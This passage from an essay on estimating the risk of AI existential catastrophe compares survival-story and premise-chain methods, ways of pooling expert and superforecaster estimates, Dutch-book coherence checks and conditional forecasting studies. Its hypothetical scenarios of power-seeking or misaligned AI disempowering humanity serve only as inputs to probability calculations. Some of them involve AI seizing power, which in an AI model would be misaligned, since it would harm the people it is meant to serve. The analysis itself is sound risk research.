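The survival-story method starts from survival but doesn't answer these objections. Any one of the four stories is enough for humanity to survive, so four cautious answers of 50% push the estimated risk towards one in 16. The method does shift the burden of explanation to optimists, who have to say how humanity will survive and defend a probability for it, whereas critics of a premise chain can call each step speculative.

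An author can include what Soares and Lifland wanted by splitting a survival story into the conditions it requires. For oversight to work, people must be able to detect and disable dangerous systems everywhere for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks add up over that long, as in Harms's example of having to survive superintelligence every year.

### Bounds from both sides

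Humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned and outside human control. None can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity so far. Cappelen and colleagues classified this as oversight, but they define oversight as "we" detecting and disabling the dangerous systems.

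An author could add a fifth story called "anything else". Dung objects that this makes the list complete without improving the estimate, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung proposes treating the survival-story estimate as an upper bound on the risk, since it leaves out some ways to survive. The usual method leaves out some ways to be destroyed, so it gives a lower bound. Authors should use both methods, and if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

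The invented forecaster can do this with her 1,000 futures. For the lower bound, she takes the chain in which growth continues, nobody responds effectively and catastrophe follows, which covers 105 futures. For the upper bound, she lists two survival stories:

- Growth falters and there is no catastrophe (665 futures).
- Growth continues, people respond effectively, and the response works (135 futures).

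These leave 200 futures, so her risk is between 10.5% and 20%. Her actual figure is 15.5%, because in 45 of the 200 growth continues, nobody responds effectively, and humanity survives anyway. She couldn't have used "growth falters" alone as a survival story, because a story must guarantee survival to count towards an upper bound, and 35 of the futures in which growth falters end in catastrophe.

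These bounds hold because her numbers are fixed and consistent. If she had misjudged the first story and given it 725 futures, her "upper bound" would have been 14%, which is too low. Dung's two bounds protect against missing stories, but not against wrong probabilities for the listed stories. In AI risk, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes. The products are therefore best read as limits on what one person can consistently believe. Someone who accepts the moderate optimist's four numbers can't consistently put the risk above 6.25%, but the true risk may well be higher.

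Comparing the two estimates can still expose a mistake. A person who answers 50% to every question gets a risk of at least 12.5% from Carlsmith's three premises and at most 6.25% from the four survival stories. The different deadlines can't explain the discrepancy, since a catastrophe by 2070 is also a catastrophe within the next few thousand years. If the person means the same thing by "catastrophe" in both cases, at least one of the seven answers has to change.

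Passing the test is weaker evidence, because both methods multiply probabilities to reach catastrophe, so a habit of choosing middling numbers lowers both answers. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are close, but both could be far too low.

Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that they have given an upper bound, and are happy to add a fifth story about many competing AIs, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might not come, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. They say this is fairly reliable "assuming you've correctly estimated each individual risk", and Dung's bounds depend on the same condition. People also know from experience why friends miss parties, but they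 have no experience of surviving superintelligence.

### Stories that affect one another

Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges facing each story are independent of the challenges facing the others. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the stories themselves are not. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the possible methods of oversight need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, those methods have failed too, so the chance that oversight works drops from 50% to 25%. The moderate optimist's risk becomes

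0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

That is 50% higher than 6.25%, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly 33%. Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a total ban on powerful AI, which has also failed if the cultural plateau has failed. This leaves only a third of the original 50%, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

Grossi's general point is right, and it gives another reason why the survival-story estimate may not be an upper bound. An author who forgets what the earlier failures imply will overestimate the probability of the later stories. But the formula already uses the probability that oversight succeeds given that alignment has failed, so Grossi has shown how someone could misjudge that probability without showing that the formula is wrong.

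The specific figures deserve little trust. They rely on the principle of indifference, which gives options equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, so they depend on how many options you list. With ten kinds of oversight, only one of which needs aligned AI, the risk would be 6.9%. The figures are also inconsistent. Grossi assumes that aligned AI guarantees the first kind of oversight, so that kind should be at least as likely as aligned AI. But the calculation gives aligned AI a probability of 50% and the first kind of oversight 25%.

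Grossi also discusses two kinds of uncertainty that the method hides. One is state-space uncertainty, which means not knowing what all the possibilities are. Adding an "anything else" story with a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If "anything else" contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range, only a figure that depends on what we assume about the unknown stories. An author can state that assumption alongside the figure, as in "6.25%, supposing that nothing outside these four stories saves us".

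Option uncertainty is uncertainty about what an action will lead to. The method records whether a ban succeeds, but a ban that governments fail to maintain may leave the world worse off than no ban. In Grossi's example, an accident frightens people into cutting funds for AI research, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. The chance that oversight works "given that the cultural plateau fails" is an average over futures in which people tried to stop AI and futures in which they didn't, but a government deciding whether to try needs a separate estimate for each case.

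The influence can also run the other way. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. They suggest that people who favour a ban should be ready to use accidents to win support for one. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, think that anger over lost jobs is more likely to lead to a ban. They note that a long ban could either give alignment research time to catch up or stall it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of fears about jobs permanently stopping automation in a whole field. The Luddites, for example, failed to stop the use of textile machinery in England.

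Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, questions whether one success is enough. Some dangers build up gradually, as banks became fragile over decades before a shock set off a financial crisis. AI might stop improving and still, by spreading through the economy and the military, leave society so fragile that some later shock destroys it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI can cause extinction over a few hundred years, it is too powerful for this to count as a technical plateau. This keeps the formula correct but makes the first number harder to estimate, because anyone estimating it must now forecast science and also rule out every slow disaster that weaker AI could cause.

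Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition excludes such futures, but think they are less likely than extinction, because AI systems that took nearly all of humanity's resources would probably take the rest too. Anyone who includes them has to check each story again, because some futures would no longer count as survival.

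### Counting too many routes to disaster

Dung suggests that authors could estimate the risk by listing separate destruction stories and adding up their probabilities. This can err in the opposite direction from a long premise chain, by making the risk look too high. Someone might list ten routes to catastrophe, give each a 5% chance, and get a total of 50%. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance on such unfamiliar questions, but if 1% was right for every route, the total should have been at most 10%. Each estimate looks cautious on its own, and the author can keep adding routes as long as they can imagine more. Often authors give no numbers at all and only remark that there are many ways for things to go wrong.

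Adding the routes' probabilities overstates the chance of at least one happening if some futures contain more than one route. If the ten routes are independent, that chance is 40%. If they all happen in the same futures, because each requires an AI that wants power and can outwit its developers, it is only 5%.

The forecaster would make this mistake if she listed "growth continues" and "growth continues under weak oversight" as separate routes. The first leads to catastrophe in 120 futures and the second in 115. Adding them gives 235, but the 115 are already included in the 120.

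Dung hopes that estimates will become more precise as more concrete scenarios are considered. Considering more scenarios does make omissions less likely, but each one adds its own error, and a sum that is too high is no longer a lower bound. An author can guard against this as Cappelen and colleagues do for survival, by putting the routes in order and estimating each one only for futures in which no earlier route has led to catastrophe. The estimate for the forecaster's second route is then zero.

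## Combining several people's conditional estimates

Averaging several people's estimates can give inconsistent results even when each person's estimates are consistent. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and estimate the probabilities of its six premises. They first worked alone, in September 2022. Later they could question one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and they gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The products below are calculated from the median estimates.

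| Premise, supposing all earlier ones | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
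| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median answer for the whole argument | 0.3% | 1% |

In the first round the product was three times higher than the answer for the whole argument, but in May 2023 the answer for the whole was five times the product. So the May 2023 result doesn't prove that splitting the argument lowers the estimate, as someone worried about the multiple-stage fallacy might conclude from that round alone.

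The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of people's own products, because the person with the middle answer to one question may have an extreme answer to another. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 100% and 40%, the second gives 40% and 100%, and the third gives 40% for both. The median for each step is 40%, and the medians multiply to 16%. But the three people's own products are 40%, 40% and 16%, so the median product is 40%.

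Some forecasters' estimates for the whole argument also didn't match the product of their own estimates for its premises. In the first round, one forecaster gave 15% for the whole argument, although that person's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with a product of 0.007%. They may have distrusted the multiplication (the survey asked them about the multiple-stage fallacy), or they may have been counting other routes to catastrophe. No method of averaging across forecasters can fix a mismatch within one person's answers.

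The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, supposing it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product, 2.4%, is higher than the 1%, but the questions differ. The 2.4% covers 130 more years and includes catastrophes in which some of Carlsmith's premises are false. "AGI" and "APS system" also have different definitions, which is how the same group could give a 40% chance to AGI and an 80% chance to APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith accepts that these two figures are compatible but wonders whether the definitions justify so large a gap.

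The 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, while the 1% is unconditional, so the two should not be compared directly. Dividing the 1% by the 80% for premise 1 gives a risk of about 1.3%, conditional on APS systems becoming possible.

Carlsmith assigned 95% to premise 6 and regards it as largely a question of ethics, so two people could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Leaving out premise 6, the May 2023 medians multiply to 0.5%.

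### Averaging the conditionals, or conditioning the average

Suppose one expert assigns a probability of 0.9 to continued growth and 0.1 to catastrophe given growth. A second expert assigns 0.1 and 0.8, respectively. What is their combined estimate of the probability of catastrophe if growth continues?

The obvious answer is the average of 0.1 and 0.8, which is 0.45. The other approach is to combine their whole views and then suppose that growth continues. Take 1,000 futures from each expert. The first expert's include 900 with growth, of which 90 end in catastrophe. The second's include 100 with growth, of which 80 end in catastrophe. Together they have 1,000 futures with growth and 170 catastrophes among them, so the answer is 0.17. As a formula, for two people with equal weight:

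pooled P(Y|X) = [P₁(X) × P₁(Y|X) + P₂(X) × P₂(Y|X)] / [P₁(X) + P₂(X)].

This is still an average of the two conditional estimates, but it weights each one by how likely that expert thought growth was, so the weights here are nine to one.

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give an example that supports this weighting. Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing. Daniel thinks the horse Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks this very unlikely. Both then read in the newspaper that Sugar won. It seems right to trust Daniel more than before about today's race, since he did better on a related question. A theorem Howard Raiffa published in 1968 shows that averaging whole views has this effect, making each person's new weight proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence. Similarly, if growth continues, the first expert will have been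 right about something the second got badly wrong.

The 0.45 is better in at least two situations. One is when somebody *makes* growth continue. Growth is then no evidence about which expert understands AI better, so their weights should stay equal. (This assumes that each expert's conditional estimate is also their estimate of what would happen if somebody made growth continue.) The other is when skill at forecasting growth is only weakly related to skill at judging danger. A safety expert might be wrong about chip supply for reasons that have no bearing on the 0.8.

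The experts can't sensibly multiply the 0.45 by their average probability for growth, which is 0.5. That would make the probability of growth *and* catastrophe 22.5%, when one expert puts it at 9% and the other at 8%. A combined estimate should sometimes lie outside the range of the individual ones. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure, which seems a reason for more confidence. But the two doctors' opinions support each other, whereas the 22.5% combines one expert's high probability for growth with the other's high probability for catastrophe given growth, and neither expert holds both views.

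### Stage estimates that rise and fall together

The same arithmetic affects premise chains. Suppose one person gives 0.9 to each of two stages and another gives 0.1 to each. Averaging each stage and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying each person's numbers and then averaging gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance of their estimates, which measures how far people who give higher estimates for one stage also give higher estimates for the other. If one person had instead given 0.9 and then 0.1, and the other 0.1 and then 0.9, both products would have been 0.09, and averaging each stage first would have given 0.25, which is too high.

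Real estimates of AI risk seem to be more like the first case. Before the superforecasters, a dozen other people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and nine of them gave a probability for every premise. Averaging their probabilities for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities and then averaging the products gives 11.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the larger figure comes from two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose probabilities multiply to 44% and 30%. Among the 20 superforecasters who answered every question in the first round, the two methods give 0.9% and 1.5%.

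A survey of 111 AI experts suggests why people's estimates for different stages tend to rise and fall together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts' beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Such a person would probably give low numbers for both misalignment and loss of control in a premise chain. This evidence is indirect, since Field asked about agreement with statements, not about the probabilities of stages. Also, only a tenth of the people invited took part.

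Averaging stage by stage therefore gives the probability that an imaginary person who is moderately worried about every stage would assign to the whole chain. The actual group might consist mostly of people who are hardly worried and a few who are very worried.

### Arithmetic and geometric pooling

Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. The averages so far have been arithmetic, meaning the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. In geometric pooling, you start with a list of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. For each possibility, you multiply all *n* people's probabilities and take the *n*th root, then scale the results so that they sum to 1. With only two possibilities, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

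The choice of averaging method matters most when the estimates are far apart or close to zero. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts whose estimates are 10% and 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

To see how this affects a conditional estimate, suppose the invented forecaster has a colleague. The colleague thinks continued growth is much more likely than she does (0.80) but less dangerous (a risk of 0.10), and agrees with her that the risk is 0.05 if growth falters.

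| | Forecaster | Colleague | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and catastrophe | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.118 |
| Growth, no catastrophe | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.433 |
| No growth, catastrophe | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.022 |
| No growth, no catastrophe | 0.665 | 0.19 | 0.4275 | 0.427 |

The arithmetic pool gives a risk of 0.10/0.55, or 18%, given growth. If the two first learned that growth had continued and then pooled, they would average 0.40 and 0.10 and get 25%. The geometric pool gives 21% in either order.

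In other words, geometric pooling commutes with updating. Elkin and Pettigrew report Albert Madansky's 1964 theorem that arithmetic pooling of two people's views does so only in special cases: one person has all the weight, or the two agree on the probability of X or on the probability of Y given X. If a committee's answer depends on whether it pooled before or after the news arrived, people may suspect that it chose the order to get the answer it wanted.

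But geometric pooling achieves this by ignoring each person's probability for X, which cancels out of the calculation. For the two experts with 0.1 and 0.8, it gives 0.40 however confident either had been that growth would stop. In the horse race, it would give Daniel no credit for having been right. Elkin and Pettigrew therefore doubt that commuting is always desirable. Their doubt seems justified for AI forecasts, where being right about the trend is often evidence of a person's judgement.

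A stronger argument for geometric pooling applies when people have seen different evidence. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine two people with the same initial probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know the result. The geometric pool makes "heads, then tails" certain, because that is the only result neither has ruled out. The arithmetic pool gives it a probability of only one in three. But Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that other rules pass the same test, and that it would be easier for the two people to tell each other what they saw. People who estimate AI risk mostly rely on the same published arguments, so they have less private evidence to combine.

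Geometric pooling also has two awkward features:

- One person's zero settles the matter. The superforecasters' spreadsheet records 0.0% for one person's answer to premise 5, and an unadjusted geometric pool would make the risk zero however worried everyone else was.
- The answer depends on how finely you divide the possibilities. Pooled over the four rows in the table, the forecaster and her colleague put the overall risk at 14.0%. Pooled over just "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", their overall figures of 15.5% and 9% give 11.9%. The arithmetic pool gives 12.25% both times.

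### The same answers, from 1.6% to 17%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran an essay contest on the future of AI. One entrant asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The entrant then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. The geometric mean of the odds came to 1.6%, which the essay presented as the best estimate of the risk.

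Several commenters objected to the geometric mean. The simulation gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk. If the simulated worlds are possibilities and only one of them is real, the overall risk can't be as low as 1.6%.

One commenter gave a simpler version with coins. You win if two coins both land heads. The first is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so you should bet using the average, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%. Anyone who used that figure would refuse a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, although the bet gains $5 on average.

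The entrant replied that the spread of results mattered more than any single summary, since a low-risk world and a high-risk one call for different policies. That is a reasonable point about where to direct research, but it doesn't justify using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe.

The simulation also mixed different people's answers within each chain, which removes any tendency for one person's estimates to rise and fall together. When a commenter asked about this, the entrant recalculated with each person's answers kept together:

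| | Geometric mean of the odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step taken from a random person | 1.6% | about 9.6% |
| Each person's own steps multiplied | about 2.3% | about 17.3% |

Estimates from the same survey differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because of the choice of mean. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because some answers are missing.

Which mean is right depends on what the numbers represent. If they are probabilities under mutually exclusive possibilities, like the two kinds of coin, the arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability. If they are several well-informed people's overall forecasts of one event, there is a better case for the geometric mean, which outperformed both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large empirical comparisons. But such comparisons need questions with known answers, and nobody has a collection of those about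 human extinction. For conditional estimates, the arithmetic mean also keeps all the pooled probabilities consistent with one another, however anyone divides the possibilities.

### What agreement shows

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

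Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent. The answers probably reflect training data that includes published expert surveys, as well as developers' choices about how their models should answer. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Agreement on 10% would be more impressive among 241 people who had reached it by separate lines of evidence.

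A standard formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of a large sample. If every source is equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* sources is as good as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, the 241 models would be worth fewer than ten independent sources. With *r* = 0.5, they would be worth two. The models' close agreement doesn't show that *r* is low, because a mistake that they all share moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread as it was.

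A better test is whether the models would have answered differently if the risk were different. Kauk suggests checking whether their estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, which hints that the models may be doing more than copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But price is only a rough guide to capability, and a more capable model might just be better at recalling what pessimistic experts have written. The question also had no "if" clause, so the 10% can't be compared with anyone's estimate of the risk given continued growth.

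Human estimates depend on one another too. Robins already gave weight to superforecasters in reaching a p(doom) of 17%, so a pool that included both would count the superforecasters twice. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for not moving far towards the superforecasters' 1%: the original estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower. That justifies a small change, but some change is still needed. As Carlsmith acknowledges, anyone who would have become more worried if the superforecasters had given higher numbers must become at least somewhat less worried when they give lower ones.

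### An order of work

A group that wants a combined conditional estimate should leave the conditional until last.

1. **Collect each person's joint estimates.** Agree on one wording for X and Y, including the dates. Then ask everyone for P(X), P(Y|X) and P(Y|not X), and use these to fill in the four cells of their table. Asking only for P(Y|X) throws away the information needed to weight it.

2. **Check each table before combining it with others.** Ask separately for the overall risk and see whether it matches. If someone says 15% and their table gives 0.4%, send both figures back and let that person decide which to change. Also ask what each estimate relies on, and give less weight to people who are mostly repeating one another.

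3. **Pool the cells.** Take the arithmetic mean of each cell across people. Medians are less sensitive to extreme answers, but the four medians may not sum to 1. Settle the weights before anyone sees the result.

4. **Derive the conditional.** Divide the pooled probability of X and Y by the pooled probability of X.

For a premise chain, the first step is to multiply each person's stage probabilities together before averaging across people. For the forecaster and her colleague, the four steps give a 55% chance of continued growth, an overall risk of 12.25%, and a risk of 18% if growth continues. If they are advising a government on whether to *make* growth continue, they should first check that neither would change their estimate of the risk under growth if somebody had brought that growth about. They should then take those two estimates from the individual tables and average them with equal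 weight, which gives 25%.

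## Testing a claim whose "if" clause may never come true

A group can pool its estimates carefully and still be badly wrong. People usually check an estimate by waiting for the outcome, but this often fails when the estimate is conditional. In 700 of the forecaster's 1,000 futures, growth falters, so nobody can score her estimate of 0.40. In another 120, growth continues and catastrophe follows, which may leave nobody alive to score it. In the remaining 180, growth continues, 2040 passes safely, and her estimate scores worse than an estimate of zero. A scheme that pays forecasters in 2041 for their accuracy about extinction therefore rewards low estimates, whatever the true risk was.

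### Called-off bets and sure losses

De Finetti treated a conditional probability as the price of a bet that is called off if the condition isn't met. Suppose the forecaster pays $40 for a ticket that returns $100 if growth continues and catastrophe follows. If growth falters, she gets her $40 back, as in a conditional prediction market.

| Outcome | Her probability | Ticket returns | Her net result |
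|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and catastrophe | 0.12 | $100 | +$60 |
| Growth, no catastrophe | 0.18 | $0 | −$40 |
| Growth falters | 0.70 | $40 | $0 |

Her expected gain (0.12 × $60) and expected loss (0.18 × $40) are both $7.20, so $40 is a fair price by her own estimates.

She could instead buy two ordinary bets. One pays $100 if growth continues and catastrophe follows, and is worth $12 to her. The other pays $40 if growth falters, and is worth 0.70 × $40, or $28. Together they cost $40 and pay the same as the called-off ticket in each of the three cases. If she prices the ticket differently from the pair of bets, somebody can exploit the difference.

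Say she keeps her 0.30 and 0.40, but when someone asks her separately for the probability of growth *and* catastrophe, she says 0.05. A bettor buys the two ordinary tickets from her for $5 and $28, and sells her the called-off ticket for $40. She has now paid out $7 more than she received, and no outcome can win it back:

- If growth continues and catastrophe follows, she owes $100 on one ticket and collects $100 on another.
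- If growth continues without catastrophe, nobody owes anything.
- If growth falters, she owes $40 and gets a $40 refund.

A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) restates de Finetti's theorem that probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits them all, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The test needs only the prices of the bets, so it applies to extinction even though nobody expects to collect on such a bet. But bad estimates can easily pass it. Someone who gave 0.30 for the "if" clause, 0.99 for extinction given that clause, and 0.297 for both would be safe from a sure loss even if the 0.99 were far too high.

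### When the condition has already come true

The best evidence about a conditional forecast comes from cases where X has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of expert and superforecaster judgement, has one such case. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk that people cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The participants gave a baseline estimate, then new estimates on the supposition that large language models had reached various capabilities, with and without safeguards. The Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

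| Supposition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from getting round their models' restrictions, and the law makes DNA suppliers screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows separate the risk with particular safeguards from the risk without them, as the forecaster did with her estimates of 0.10 and 0.70. They also specify the response, so a reader can check whether it has happened.

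Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. The question had supposed a result in the first quarter of 2026, so the condition came true nearly a year early. Judging by their own forecasts, the experts should have been surprised. Dividing their median forecasts, 0.3% by 1.5%, puts the chance of such a result by early 2026 at no more than 20%, although a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one expert thought.

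So far, this has tested the experts' timing but not their 1.5% estimate, and even 2028 will provide little evidence about that estimate. Compare an annual risk of 0.3% with one of 1.5%. A year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by 0.997 to 0.985, a difference of about 1%. If the risks stayed constant, it would take about 57 such years to favour the lower estimate by two to one, whereas a single epidemic would favour the higher one by five to one.

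A quicker test is to check a step between X and Y. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on lab tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models from summer 2025. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

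| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of novices, so it did not show that AI had helped. This gives some reason to doubt the 1.5%, since a model can apparently match virologists on a written test without helping novices much in a laboratory. The trial isn't conclusive, because newer models may help more and skilled people might also misuse AI.

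When the forecasters learned the result, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By their own account, the median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

This group started from an estimate of 0.3%, although the Institute surveyed them after o3 had matched the virologists, when the earlier experts' conditional estimate would have suggested something nearer 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people answering mostly different questions, but it suggests that people don't always adopt their conditional estimate when its condition comes true. They may not have heard the news, or it may have seemed less alarming as a fact than as a supposition.

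### Questions that will have answers sooner

If X is years away, an author can look for an earlier event that would change her estimate, and say in advance by how much. Suppose the invented forecaster considers this question: by the end of 2028, will a developer have to shut down an expensive AI system because it tried to gain power? She thinks "yes" is 25% likely. She sorts her 1,000 futures by the answer:

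| Answer | Futures | Chance of continued growth | Risk given growth | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 250 | 40% | 60% | 32% |
| No | 750 | 27% | 30% | 10% |
| Not yet known | 1,000 | 30% | 40% | 15.5% |

A "yes" would raise her overall risk from 15.5% to 32%, and a "no" would lower it to 10%. The risk given growth changes too, so rigidity fails, and she couldn't get these figures by changing P(X) alone. Her current 15.5% has to be the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If every answer she can imagine would make her more worried, her current estimate is too low.

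In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method of finding such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would change this estimate, often one for each of several dates, and gave a new estimate supposing each had happened. The answers form a tree in which every branch supposes the ones before it. Staff turned them into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them, and picked 13 for a longer survey of eight superforecasters and 11 experts.

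They scored each question by its "value of information", which is high when the answer is uncertain and would change the estimate a lot. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best question overall, about AI killing more than a million people and the world failing to respond effectively, would remove only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. That is a bigger effect than it sounds, because the forecaster's question about the shutdown, which could double her estimate, would remove only about 7% of her uncertainty by the usual measure, entropy.

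The highest-rated question for 2030 in both groups was whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of the original 0.1% comes from futures where the event happens. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the estimate should fall by about half, and anyone can check whether it does.

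Another question is whether aligned AGI will exist by 2070. If it does not, the experts would on average multiply their risk estimates by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. An author who plans to use such a question as a test should therefore ask separately about AGI and about alignment.

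The estimates in this study are fragile. Between two surveys, the superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, even though none of the questions had resolved. It rose mainly because two people changed their minds, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. More people can now take part, since Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs four of the most informative questions with the question about extinction. But even with thousands of participants, the method would only show whether people revise their estimates as they said they would, and the size of the revision would still be their own judgement.

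### Coherence without an outcome

McCaslin and colleagues' survey also checked answers as people entered them. If someone's estimate of the overall risk was lower than P(X) × P(Y|X), the software prompted them to revise their answers. A stricter check is to ask people for P(X and Y) as well, as the bettor did with the forecaster.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies this check to AI models, again with a called-off bet. It also shows how to repair an incoherent set of answers. The method looks for three coherent probabilities that beat the original three by the same amount whatever happens, according to a scoring rule. With a logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the forecaster's inconsistent answers change like this:

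| | Her answers | Repaired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Catastrophe, given growth | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Growth and catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The repaired answers score slightly better in all three outcomes, so she can improve her forecast without learning anything new about AI. But the repair is a compromise between her answers. If her 0.40 came from months of work and her 0.05 was a slip, she should correct the 0.05 to 0.12 and keep the others unchanged.

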